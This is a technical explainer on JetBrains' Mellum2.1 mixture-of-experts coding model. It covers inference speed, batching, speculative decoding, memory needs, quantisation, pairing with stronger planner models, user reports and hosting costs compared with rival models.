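Attention and the final token table, which are outside the experts, account for 0.8 billion of the 2.2 billion parameters, and the network uses them for every token. When JetBrains tried two active experts instead of eight, the experts' work fell by three quarters, but the delay fell by only a third.

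A simple model gives a rough size for these fixed costs. Suppose that each token takes a fixed time F, the same for both models, plus the time to fetch its active parameters. If the unit is the time it takes to fetch a billion parameters, then

(F + 9) / (F + 2.5) = 1.4

which gives F ≈ 14. Fixed costs would then make up about 85% of Mellum2.1's time per token, close to the share that the June figures imply for Mellum2.

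The fixed overhead probably differs between models in practice. Qwen3.5 has the hybrid design that JetBrains found slow on short inputs, which would help explain why Mellum2 only tied with Qwen2.5-7B while Mellum2.1 clearly beats Qwen3.5 9B.

Laptop memory is many times slower than an H100's, so fetching the weights takes up more of the total time. On a laptop, Mellum2.1 should therefore be more than 1.4 times as fast as Qwen3.5 9B on a single request, provided the whole model fits in memory.

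### What happens when a server handles many requests

A busy server processes requests in batches. In each pass, it generates the next token for every request in the batch. A dense model benefits greatly from this because the chip fetches each parameter once and uses it for all the tokens.

In a mixture of experts, different tokens need different experts. If the router chose eight of the 64 experts at random for each token, the expected share of a layer's experts that a batch of n tokens needs would be

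1 − (1 − 8/64)ⁿ

The table shows how quickly that share grows, and how many parameters the chip has to fetch in each pass as a result.

| Tokens in the batch | Experts needed in each layer | Parameters fetched, Mellum2.1 | Parameters fetched, Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 2.2 billion | 9 billion |
| 2 | 23% | 3.4 billion | 9 billion |
| 8 | 66% | 8.1 billion | 9 billion |
| 16 | 88% | 10.6 billion | 9 billion |
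| 32 | 99% | 11.8 billion | 9 billion |

Mellum2.1 and Qwen3.5 9B fetch the same amount with about ten requests, and Mellum2.1 fetches more beyond that because it is the larger model. Real routers don't choose at random, and tokens from similar code probably share some experts, so the true shares may be a little lower. They are unlikely to be much lower, because JetBrains trained the router to spread tokens across the experts.

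Each token passes through only eight experts per layer at any batch size, so Mellum2.1 still does about 3.6 times less arithmetic per token than Qwen3.5 9B.

This is probably why its lead grows under heavy load even though it no longer saves anything on fetching. In a large batch, many tokens share the fixed costs and the fetching, so arithmetic, which stays the same for each token, makes up a larger part of the total. Input increases that share further, because reading a prompt takes a lot of arithmetic for each parameter fetched, and in the June test the server read nine tokens for every one it wrote.

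The lead is still well below 3.6. With 32 tokens in a batch, each expert gets only four on average, and chips are less efficient at many small calculations than at a few large ones. The server also has to read the KV cache of every request, which takes time regardless of how many experts the model uses.

For coding agents, the chip can have to read more data from the cache than from the parameters. A request of 29,000 tokens, about the average for an agent in Together AI's data, needs roughly 0.46 gigabytes of cache in Mellum2.1. With 26 such requests at once, the caches hold as much data as all 12 billion parameters at 8 bits each, and the chip has to read the caches in every pass.

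AlternativeTo's figures cover a single request and a loaded server. They don't show whether Mellum2.1's lead shrinks in between, at around ten simultaneous requests. At that load, the model no longer saves time by fetching fewer weights, but the batch may still be too small for arithmetic to affect speed much. A small team sharing one server could easily send that many requests at once.

### Getting two tokens from one pass

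Mellum2.1 uses speculative decoding, in which its small, fast MTP head drafts tokens and the main network checks them. vLLM (2026) explains the general procedure.

For example, after `for i in`, the main network generates `range` and the head drafts the opening bracket. In the next pass, the main network processes `range` and the bracket together. If it also predicts a bracket after `range`, the program accepts the draft. The network's output for the bracket then supplies another token, perhaps `10`, so the pass produces two tokens instead of one.

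If the draft differs from the main network's token, the program discards the draft and uses the network's token. The pass then yields one token, as it would have without the head. Because the main network determines every token either way, speculative decoding makes the model faster without changing the quality of its answers.

If the program accepts a draft with probability p, a pass yields an average of 1 + p tokens. The speed-up is

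S = (1 + p) / (1 + c)

where c is the extra time for running the head and checking its draft, as a share of a normal pass. In October, JetBrains reported a speed-up of about 1.6 on a single request. With no extra cost at all, that would require p = 0.6, and the November figure of up to 1.8 would require p = 0.8. If the extra work added 10% to each pass, the required values would be 0.76 and 0.98.

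An acceptance rate of 98% seems too high for ordinary use, so either the overhead is well below 10% or the 1.8 figure comes from very predictable text. Code contains a lot of such text, including closing brackets and variable names that appeared a few lines earlier. In vLLM's tests, the effect on throughput depended on the model, the drafting method, the number of drafted tokens and the type of work.

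The program could also use the head more than once before each check, feeding it the first draft token to get a second. vLLM supports this. If each draft token is accepted with probability p when the one before it was correct, a pass with two drafts yields 1 + p + p² tokens on average. A speed-up of 1.8 would then need a p of only about 0.52, again assuming that drafting and checking add no time. However, the second draft is usually less reliable, and JetBrains trained the head to predict only one extra token ahead.

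Checking a draft adds more work in a mixture of experts than in a dense model, because the two tokens may need different experts. With random routing, the chip fetches 3.4 billion parameters instead of 2.2 billion, about 55% more. If fetching took up all the time, even perfect drafts would make the model only 1.3 times as fast. JetBrains measured 1.6 times on a data-centre chip, which is further evidence that fetching takes a small part of the time there. On a laptop, the gain could well be lower.

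One developer on Hugging Face had raised this doubt after the June release, noting that the large gains reported were mainly for big dense models. JetBrains replied that the head should speed up Mellum2 as well, but would probably need "healing" first. Reinforcement learning had changed the main network, so the head had to learn to predict the network's new outputs.

The gain should also shrink on a busy server. With one request, the chip has spare arithmetic capacity, so checking a second token adds little time. Under heavy load, rejected drafts use capacity that could have gone to other users' requests.

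Kojic and colleagues removed the head before taking the June measurements. The speed-ups of 1.6 and 1.8 compare Mellum2.1 with the head on against the same model with it off. AlternativeTo doesn't say whether the head was on for the November comparison with Qwen3.5 9B, but it attributes the lead to the small number of active parameters and mentions the head separately, which suggests that the head was off.

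If the speculative-decoding head was off for both models, switching it on could make Mellum2.1 about 2.2 times as fast as Qwen3.5 9B on a single request (1.4 × 1.6). If it was on for Mellum2.1 alone, Mellum2.1 without it would be slower than Qwen3.5 9B, at about 0.9 times the speed. Other models can also use speculative decoding, and vLLM's tests included larger Qwen3.5 models, so a fair comparison would let both models use it.

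### Writing half as many tokens

The Instruct and Thinking versions have the same network, so they take about the same time to generate a token. Generating half as many tokens should therefore halve the generation time. The overall time saved depends on what else the task involves.

When a model spends nearly all of a task's time writing, writing fewer tokens shortens the task almost in proportion. Caveman's *Introducing Caveling-2-Mini* (2026) describes a version of Inkling 2 Mini trained to reason more briefly. Its developer had both models build a small browser game and then convert it to 3D. The original wrote 336,715 tokens in 41.3 minutes. The more concise version wrote about half as many, 167,655, in slightly less than half the time, 19.5 minutes.

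Short answers benefit less from fast generation, because reading the surrounding code and sending data over the network take time however short the answer is. Zed, a company that makes a code editor, cut the average output of its edit-prediction model by 67%, from about 270 tokens to 90, but the median response time fell by only 28%, from 189 to 136 milliseconds. If response time rises steadily with output length, roughly 110 milliseconds of each response went to something other than generating text.

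A coding agent falls between these cases because it also reads files and waits for commands to finish. The figures in the following example are illustrative, not measurements of Mellum2.1. An agent fixes a bug in 30 turns. The Thinking version writes 400 tokens per turn and the Instruct version 200, both at 200 tokens per second. Each turn adds 2,000 tokens of new input, which the model reads at 20,000 tokens per second. The commands take 40 seconds in total.

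| | Thinking | Instruct | Instruct with MTP head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 12,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Writing | 60 s | 30 s | 19 s |
| Reading new input | 3 s | 3 s | 3 s |
| Running commands | 40 s | 40 s | 40 s |
| Total | 103 s | 73 s | 62 s |

Halving the tokens shortens the job by 29%. The MTP head, which makes writing 1.6 times as fast, cuts the remaining time by another 15%. Together they make writing 3.2 times as fast but the whole job only 1.7 times as fast. If slow tests made the commands take ten minutes, the Instruct version would finish less than 5% sooner than the Thinking version.

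Reading takes only three seconds because of the KV cache. Without it, the Instruct version would process about a million input tokens over the job, which would take roughly 50 seconds, more time than the shorter answers save. A developer who runs the model for an agent should therefore check that the server keeps the cache between turns.

The example also assumes that both versions succeed in the same number of turns. If a developer tries the Instruct version first, without the MTP head, and gives any failed job to the Thinking version, each failure adds 73 seconds to the 103 that the Thinking version needs. Trying the Instruct version first saves time on average only if it fails on fewer than about 29% of the jobs. It should stay below that rate on small fixes, but probably not on bugs as hard as those in SWE-bench Verified.

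## Running it and giving it work

A computer running Mellum2.1 Instruct needs enough memory for all 12.15 billion of its parameters, although the model uses only about 2.5 billion of them per token. The parameters take up 24.3 gigabytes at 16 bits each and would take up 6.1 gigabytes at 4 bits each.

Leaving the experts on disk and fetching them when needed would be very slow. Each token passes through experts with 1.39 billion parameters in total, or about 0.7 gigabytes at 4 bits each. A drive that reads 5 gigabytes per second would take 0.14 seconds to load them, which limits the model to about seven tokens per second unless many of the experts it needs are already in memory.

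A 4-bit model file takes up more than 4 bits per parameter because it contains scaling factors and keeps some parameters at higher precision. JetBrains' *Junie Local*, a help page for the company's local coding agent, lists a compressed 27-billion-parameter Qwen model at about 16 gigabytes, or roughly 4.7 bits per parameter. The table applies that rate to Mellum2.1 and adds about 1.9 gigabytes for the KV cache of one maximum-length request.

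| Format | Bits per parameter | Model | Model and full KV cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 24.3 GB | 26.2 GB |
| Q8_0 | 8.5 | 12.9 GB | 14.8 GB |
| Q6_K | 6.6 | 10.0 GB | 11.9 GB |
| Q4_K_M | about 4.7 | 7.2 GB | 9.1 GB |

The program running the model also needs some memory. The vLLM project's setup guide for JetBrains' June Instruct model, which has the same network, lists a memory requirement of about 29 gigabytes at 16 bits and recommends a single A100, H100 or H200 data-centre chip.

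A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory can hold the 4-bit version, though an editor and a browser will have to share the remaining memory. A graphics card with 32 gigabytes can hold the uncompressed model for one user. A team needs more memory, since the caches for twenty simultaneous agent requests of 29,000 tokens each would add about 9 gigabytes.

### Files and server software

Both Mellum2.1 models come with GGUF files, according to AlternativeTo. Most people who run models on their own computers use this format. A GGUF file contains a model's parameters, vocabulary and settings, and the free program llama.cpp can run it on an ordinary processor or a graphics card. Ollama and LM Studio can run the same files and are easier to install.

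For the June models, JetBrains' *Mellum2 GGUF* offers five levels of compression. The Instruct model has about 15,900 downloads at Q4_K_M and 15,500 at Q8_0, but the 16-bit file has only 112. Together, the Instruct files have nearly seven times as many downloads as the Thinking files. Automated downloads may distort these counts, but the counts are consistent with JetBrains' account that local users asked for a model that answers directly.

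A company serving several developers would more likely use vLLM on a data-centre chip. The command `vllm serve`, followed by the model's name, downloads the model and starts the server. Like llama.cpp, vLLM accepts requests in OpenAI's API format, so a developer can usually connect an existing coding agent by changing the address it sends requests to.

For agent work, the developer also has to turn on tool calling in vLLM and set the format to `hermes` for Mellum2. The model requests a command by writing specially formatted text, and these settings let vLLM recognise that text and pass it to the agent as a command. Without them, the request arrives as part of an ordinary answer and nothing runs.

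For Mellum2 Instruct, JetBrains also recommends choosing each token from only the 20 most probable, dropping the least likely of those once the rest cover 95% of the probability, and using a temperature of 0.6, which favours the likelier candidates.

### What compression costs in quality

Compression, or quantisation, rounds the parameters. Suppose a small group of them lies between −0.08 and 0.07. Four bits can represent 16 values, so the file can store −0.08, −0.07 and so on up to 0.07, and a parameter of 0.034 becomes 0.03. Each error is tiny, but the model uses billions of rounded parameters to process every token. Eight bits can represent 256 values, which makes the errors about a sixteenth as large.

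Compression may reduce quality more in a mixture-of-experts model than in a dense one. On the download page for *FL-12B-MoE-2*, a version of Mellum2 adapted to the programming language COBOL, the developer FLs-AI argues that the errors are concentrated in the few experts active for each token. It calls Q4_K_M "the practical floor" and warns that quality drops sharply at 2 bits, but gives no scores for the compressed versions. Rounding can also change which experts the router chooses, as it did during reinforcement learning.

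Public benchmarks would be a poor guide to how much quality the 4-bit version loses on a particular codebase. A developer could run the 4-bit and 8-bit versions on the same 50 small tasks from their own project and compare how many pass the tests. If the results are close, the 4-bit version is the better choice because it leaves more memory for the cache and the chip reads less data for each token.

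### Dividing a job between two models

JetBrains' *The most cost efficient coding agent*, the web page for its agent Junie, advises developers to plan with a powerful model and implement with a fast one. In October, JetBrains presented Mellum2.1 as a worker for systems that divide the work this way.

Suppose an online shop written in Kotlin shows every date in the American format, and a developer wants each customer to see the format of their own country. Fourteen files contain code that formats dates. A stronger model could divide the work like this:

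| Step | Model | What would reveal a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Find every call to the old date function | Mellum2.1 Instruct | The compiler, once the old function is gone |
| Decide which dates should change | Stronger model | The developer, who reads the plan |
| Write the new function and its tests | Stronger model | The tests and the developer |
| Replace the old calls, one file at a time | Mellum2.1 Instruct | The compiler, the tests and a list of changed files |
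| Run the tests and summarise any failures | Mellum2.1 Instruct | The test program's own output |
| Find the cause of an unexpected failure | Stronger model | Another test run |
| Review the whole change | Stronger model | The developer |

The search suits a small model because it involves a lot of reading and little judgement. Mellum2.1 might read 40,000 tokens of code and return a 500-token list. If the stronger model did the search, the 40,000 tokens would stay in its context and add 800,000 tokens of input over the next 20 turns, though caching would reduce the cost. The list would add 10,000 over the same turns. This matters because JetBrains found that a local coding agent spends most of its time reading files. *How llm-d makes the most of the hardware you already have* (Hess, 2026) describes the same pattern on large servers.

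Deciding which dates should change is harder. The shop may export its orders to an accounting program that accepts only one date format, and the function call wouldn't show this. If told to replace every call, Mellum2.1 would probably replace the one used for the export too. The June model rarely objected to false assumptions in a request, so the plan has to be right before Mellum2.1 gets it.

The edits are easy to specify and check. Each request names one file and shows the old call and the new one. The agent program can reject changes to any other file and run the tests itself, so it doesn't have to rely on the model's report that they passed. If an edit fails, Mellum2.1 gets the error message and tries again. If that also fails, the stronger model takes over.

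A missed call would be harder to notice, because the shop would still work and one page would show the wrong format. Deleting the old function exposes any missed calls, since the Kotlin compiler then reports an error wherever the code still uses it. Few searches can be checked this easily. For example, no compiler could find the places the model overlooked in a search for code that assumes a week starts on Monday, so the stronger model should do that search.

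Other systems decide automatically when to use a stronger model. vLLM's *Micro-Agent* (2026) describes a router, a program that directs requests among several models. Its Confidence mode escalates only the hard cases. For code, a failed test is better evidence that a stronger model is needed than low confidence is, because a model can be confident and wrong.

Handing over a step saves money as long as the small model doesn't fail too often. If S is the cost of having the stronger model do the step, s the cost of the small model's attempt, r the cost of checking it and f the share of attempts that fail, delegation is cheaper when

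f < 1 − (s + r) / S

If the stronger model costs 10 cents, the small one 1 cent and the check 2 cents, delegating saves money as long as the small model fails less than 70% of the time. This assumes that the check catches every failure. If 2% of edits contain a mistake that gets past the tests and the review, the chance that at least one of 14 edits contains such a mistake is 1 − 0.98¹⁴, or about 25%. Good tests therefore matter more than a slightly better small model.

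### What users have done with Mellum2

In October 2026 the developer k33g used the June Instruct model as a tutor for the programming language Rust (*Learning Rust gently with Mellum2-12B-A2.5B-Instruct and Mini Me (Part 1)*, k33g, 2026). k33g ran the Q4_K_M file in Mini Me, k33g's own agent for small local models. The agent could only explain, so k33g typed the code by hand.

The lessons on writing a first program, defining a data type for a person and adding a greeting all worked. But when k33g asked how to change the values of `person`, the model instead showed how to read a name and age from the keyboard and create a new person. When k33g asked about an "existing person", it correctly said to declare the variable as changeable with `mut`.

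k33g (2026), in *Learning Rust gently with Mellum2-12B-A2.5B-Instruct and Mini Me (Part 2)*, switched to the Q8_0 file and let the agent run commands and edit files. The aim was to keep learning on a train without internet access, with a folder of documentation that the agent could search. Asked to look up how to start a project and then create it, the model found the instructions and wrote a lesson, but it created no files. k33g told it to follow its own instructions, and this time it built a project that ran.

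A person would notice an empty folder at once, but in an automated system the stronger model might read the confident explanation and move on. The agent program should therefore check that files have changed. These observations come from one person who tried a few requests and did not compare the model with any other. The summer's training in repositories targeted this kind of work, so Mellum2.1 Instruct may do better.

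For its COBOL project, the small developer FLs-AI took the open weights of Mellum2 Thinking and trained them further on 187 million tokens, about 70% of them COBOL. The resulting model solved 20 of 146 short test problems (13.70%), up from one (0.68%) before the extra training. The share of test programs that compiled rose from 12% to 48%.

The training took about 22 hours on one RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. It needed so little computing because FLs-AI used LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small correction to some of the matrices. The correction to a matrix with m rows and n columns is the product of two thin matrices, here 32 numbers wide, so it has 32 × (m + n) parameters. The 2,304-by-4,096 matrix that produces the queries has 9.4 million parameters, while its correction has 204,800. The corrections to all the attention matrices total 16.5 million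 parameters, or 0.14% of the model. FLs-AI did not train the router because changing which experts run can make the whole model slightly worse without causing any visible error.

The starting score probably understated the model's ability, because both models could write at most 2,048 tokens per problem, and a Thinking model can use up that many on reasoning before it writes any code. Part of the improvement may come from the trained model starting its code sooner. Even after training, the model failed 86% of the problems, so a bank could not let it work on its payment system unsupervised. It could still be useful for explaining old code or fixing a compiler error, where a programmer checks every answer.

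### Reasons to host a small model

Caktus, a company that builds web applications for clients, runs two Qwen models on one workstation with two graphics cards. In *How Caktus Runs and Uses Local Models*, McNulty and Copeland (2026) explain that some clients forbid outside AI services, and that the workstation keeps client code on the company's network. It also protects the company from rate limits and price changes. The models write 200 to 250 tokens per second, fast enough that the developers no longer think about speed.

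Caktus divides its work much as JetBrains suggests. A mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters handles everyday tasks, and a dense model with 27 billion parameters handles planning and long sessions. Both run in-house, so no code leaves the company. If a company paired Mellum2.1 with a planner hosted by an outside provider, that provider would see the code in the plan and the review, so running only the small model in-house gives up much of the privacy.

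A local model also works offline and during provider outages, as JetBrains points out in promoting Junie Local. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), llama.cpp creator Georgi Gerganov says he uses a local 27-billion-parameter model almost daily for "small mundane tasks".

Hosting the model does not make an agent safe. Caktus runs agents with unrestricted permissions only in isolated virtual machines that have no access to client code. A company running Mellum2.1 would also need its own safeguards against harmful requests, because the June version answered them fairly often.

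The cost is predictable, but not necessarily low. At the prices Together AI assumed, each of its agent requests cost about 0.83 cents, so a $4,000 computer would pay for itself after 480,000 requests, not counting electricity and upkeep. One developer whose agent makes 1,000 requests per working day would take almost two years to reach that number. Ten such developers would take about ten weeks, if the computer could keep up. McNulty and Copeland add that their system isn't right for everyone because it takes time to configure and maintain.

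### What larger models offer instead

JetBrains chose larger models for Junie Local, which does whole jobs on the user's machine. As of 24 November 2026, it offered two Qwen-based models with 27 billion parameters and no Mellum model, and it recommended the faster one for simpler tasks. These models need a Mac with 48 gigabytes of memory or a Windows computer with a 16-gigabyte Nvidia card. Mellum2.1 needs less than half as much memory and uses about a tenth as many parameters per token, so it is still attractive for smaller machines and for sub-agents. But a developer whose hardware can run the larger models has good reason to use them, as JetBrains does.

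Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the everyday model at Caktus, is an even closer rival. It uses only slightly more parameters per token than Mellum2.1 but has almost three times as many in total, which gives it more capacity to store knowledge. At 4.5 bits each, its parameters take up about 20 gigabytes and fit on a 32-gigabyte card. Mellum2.1's smaller size is therefore not much of an advantage on such a card, except that it leaves more memory for the caches of simultaneous requests. Caktus runs Qwen on a card of that size and serves only one request at a time.

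A company with a 96-gigabyte workstation card could run Poolside's larger open-weight coding model, Laguna S 2.1. It has 118 billion parameters, of which it uses 8 billion for each token, and would take up about 70 gigabytes at the rate used for Mellum2.1 above. It solved 70.2% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work done through typed commands.

The largest models are far ahead on difficult jobs, but the size of their lead varies from job to job. The table shows some of the results Cognition published in late November 2026 for two coding benchmarks.

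| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.8% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 65.2% | 46.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 61.5% | 43.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 | 59.7% | 19.9% |
| SWE-2.1 | 50.0% | 41.3% |

The comparison doesn't include Mellum2.1, and these tasks are much harder than the ones JetBrains intends it for. Even the best model fails more than half of FrontierCode, so a small model would have little chance of doing such work alone.

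Large models can be self-hosted too. IBM Research and Red Hat ran an open model with 753 billion parameters for thousands of coding agents at once, and Hess puts the cost at a fifth to a tenth of what commercial services charge. That takes a large organisation with many H100 chips and enough work to keep them in use.

For smaller companies, cheap hosted models are the more serious competition. JetBrains has offered Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in Junie at a 75% introductory discount, and a free tier called Junie Lite for work that doesn't need a leading model. These offers can end at any time, which is one reason to own the hardware, but they also make its cost harder to recover.

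Suppose a cheap hosted model costs a tenth as much as the strongest one and completes 70% of a company's tasks.

If the company tried the cheap model first and gave the 30% of tasks that model failed to the strongest one, it would pay 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 times the cost of using the strongest model for everything. This assumes that tests catch the failures and that the failed tasks cost no more than average. A local Mellum2.1 with running costs close to zero would be cheaper still only if it failed fewer than 40% of the same tasks. It could well manage that on small edits and searches, but probably not on whole bug fixes.
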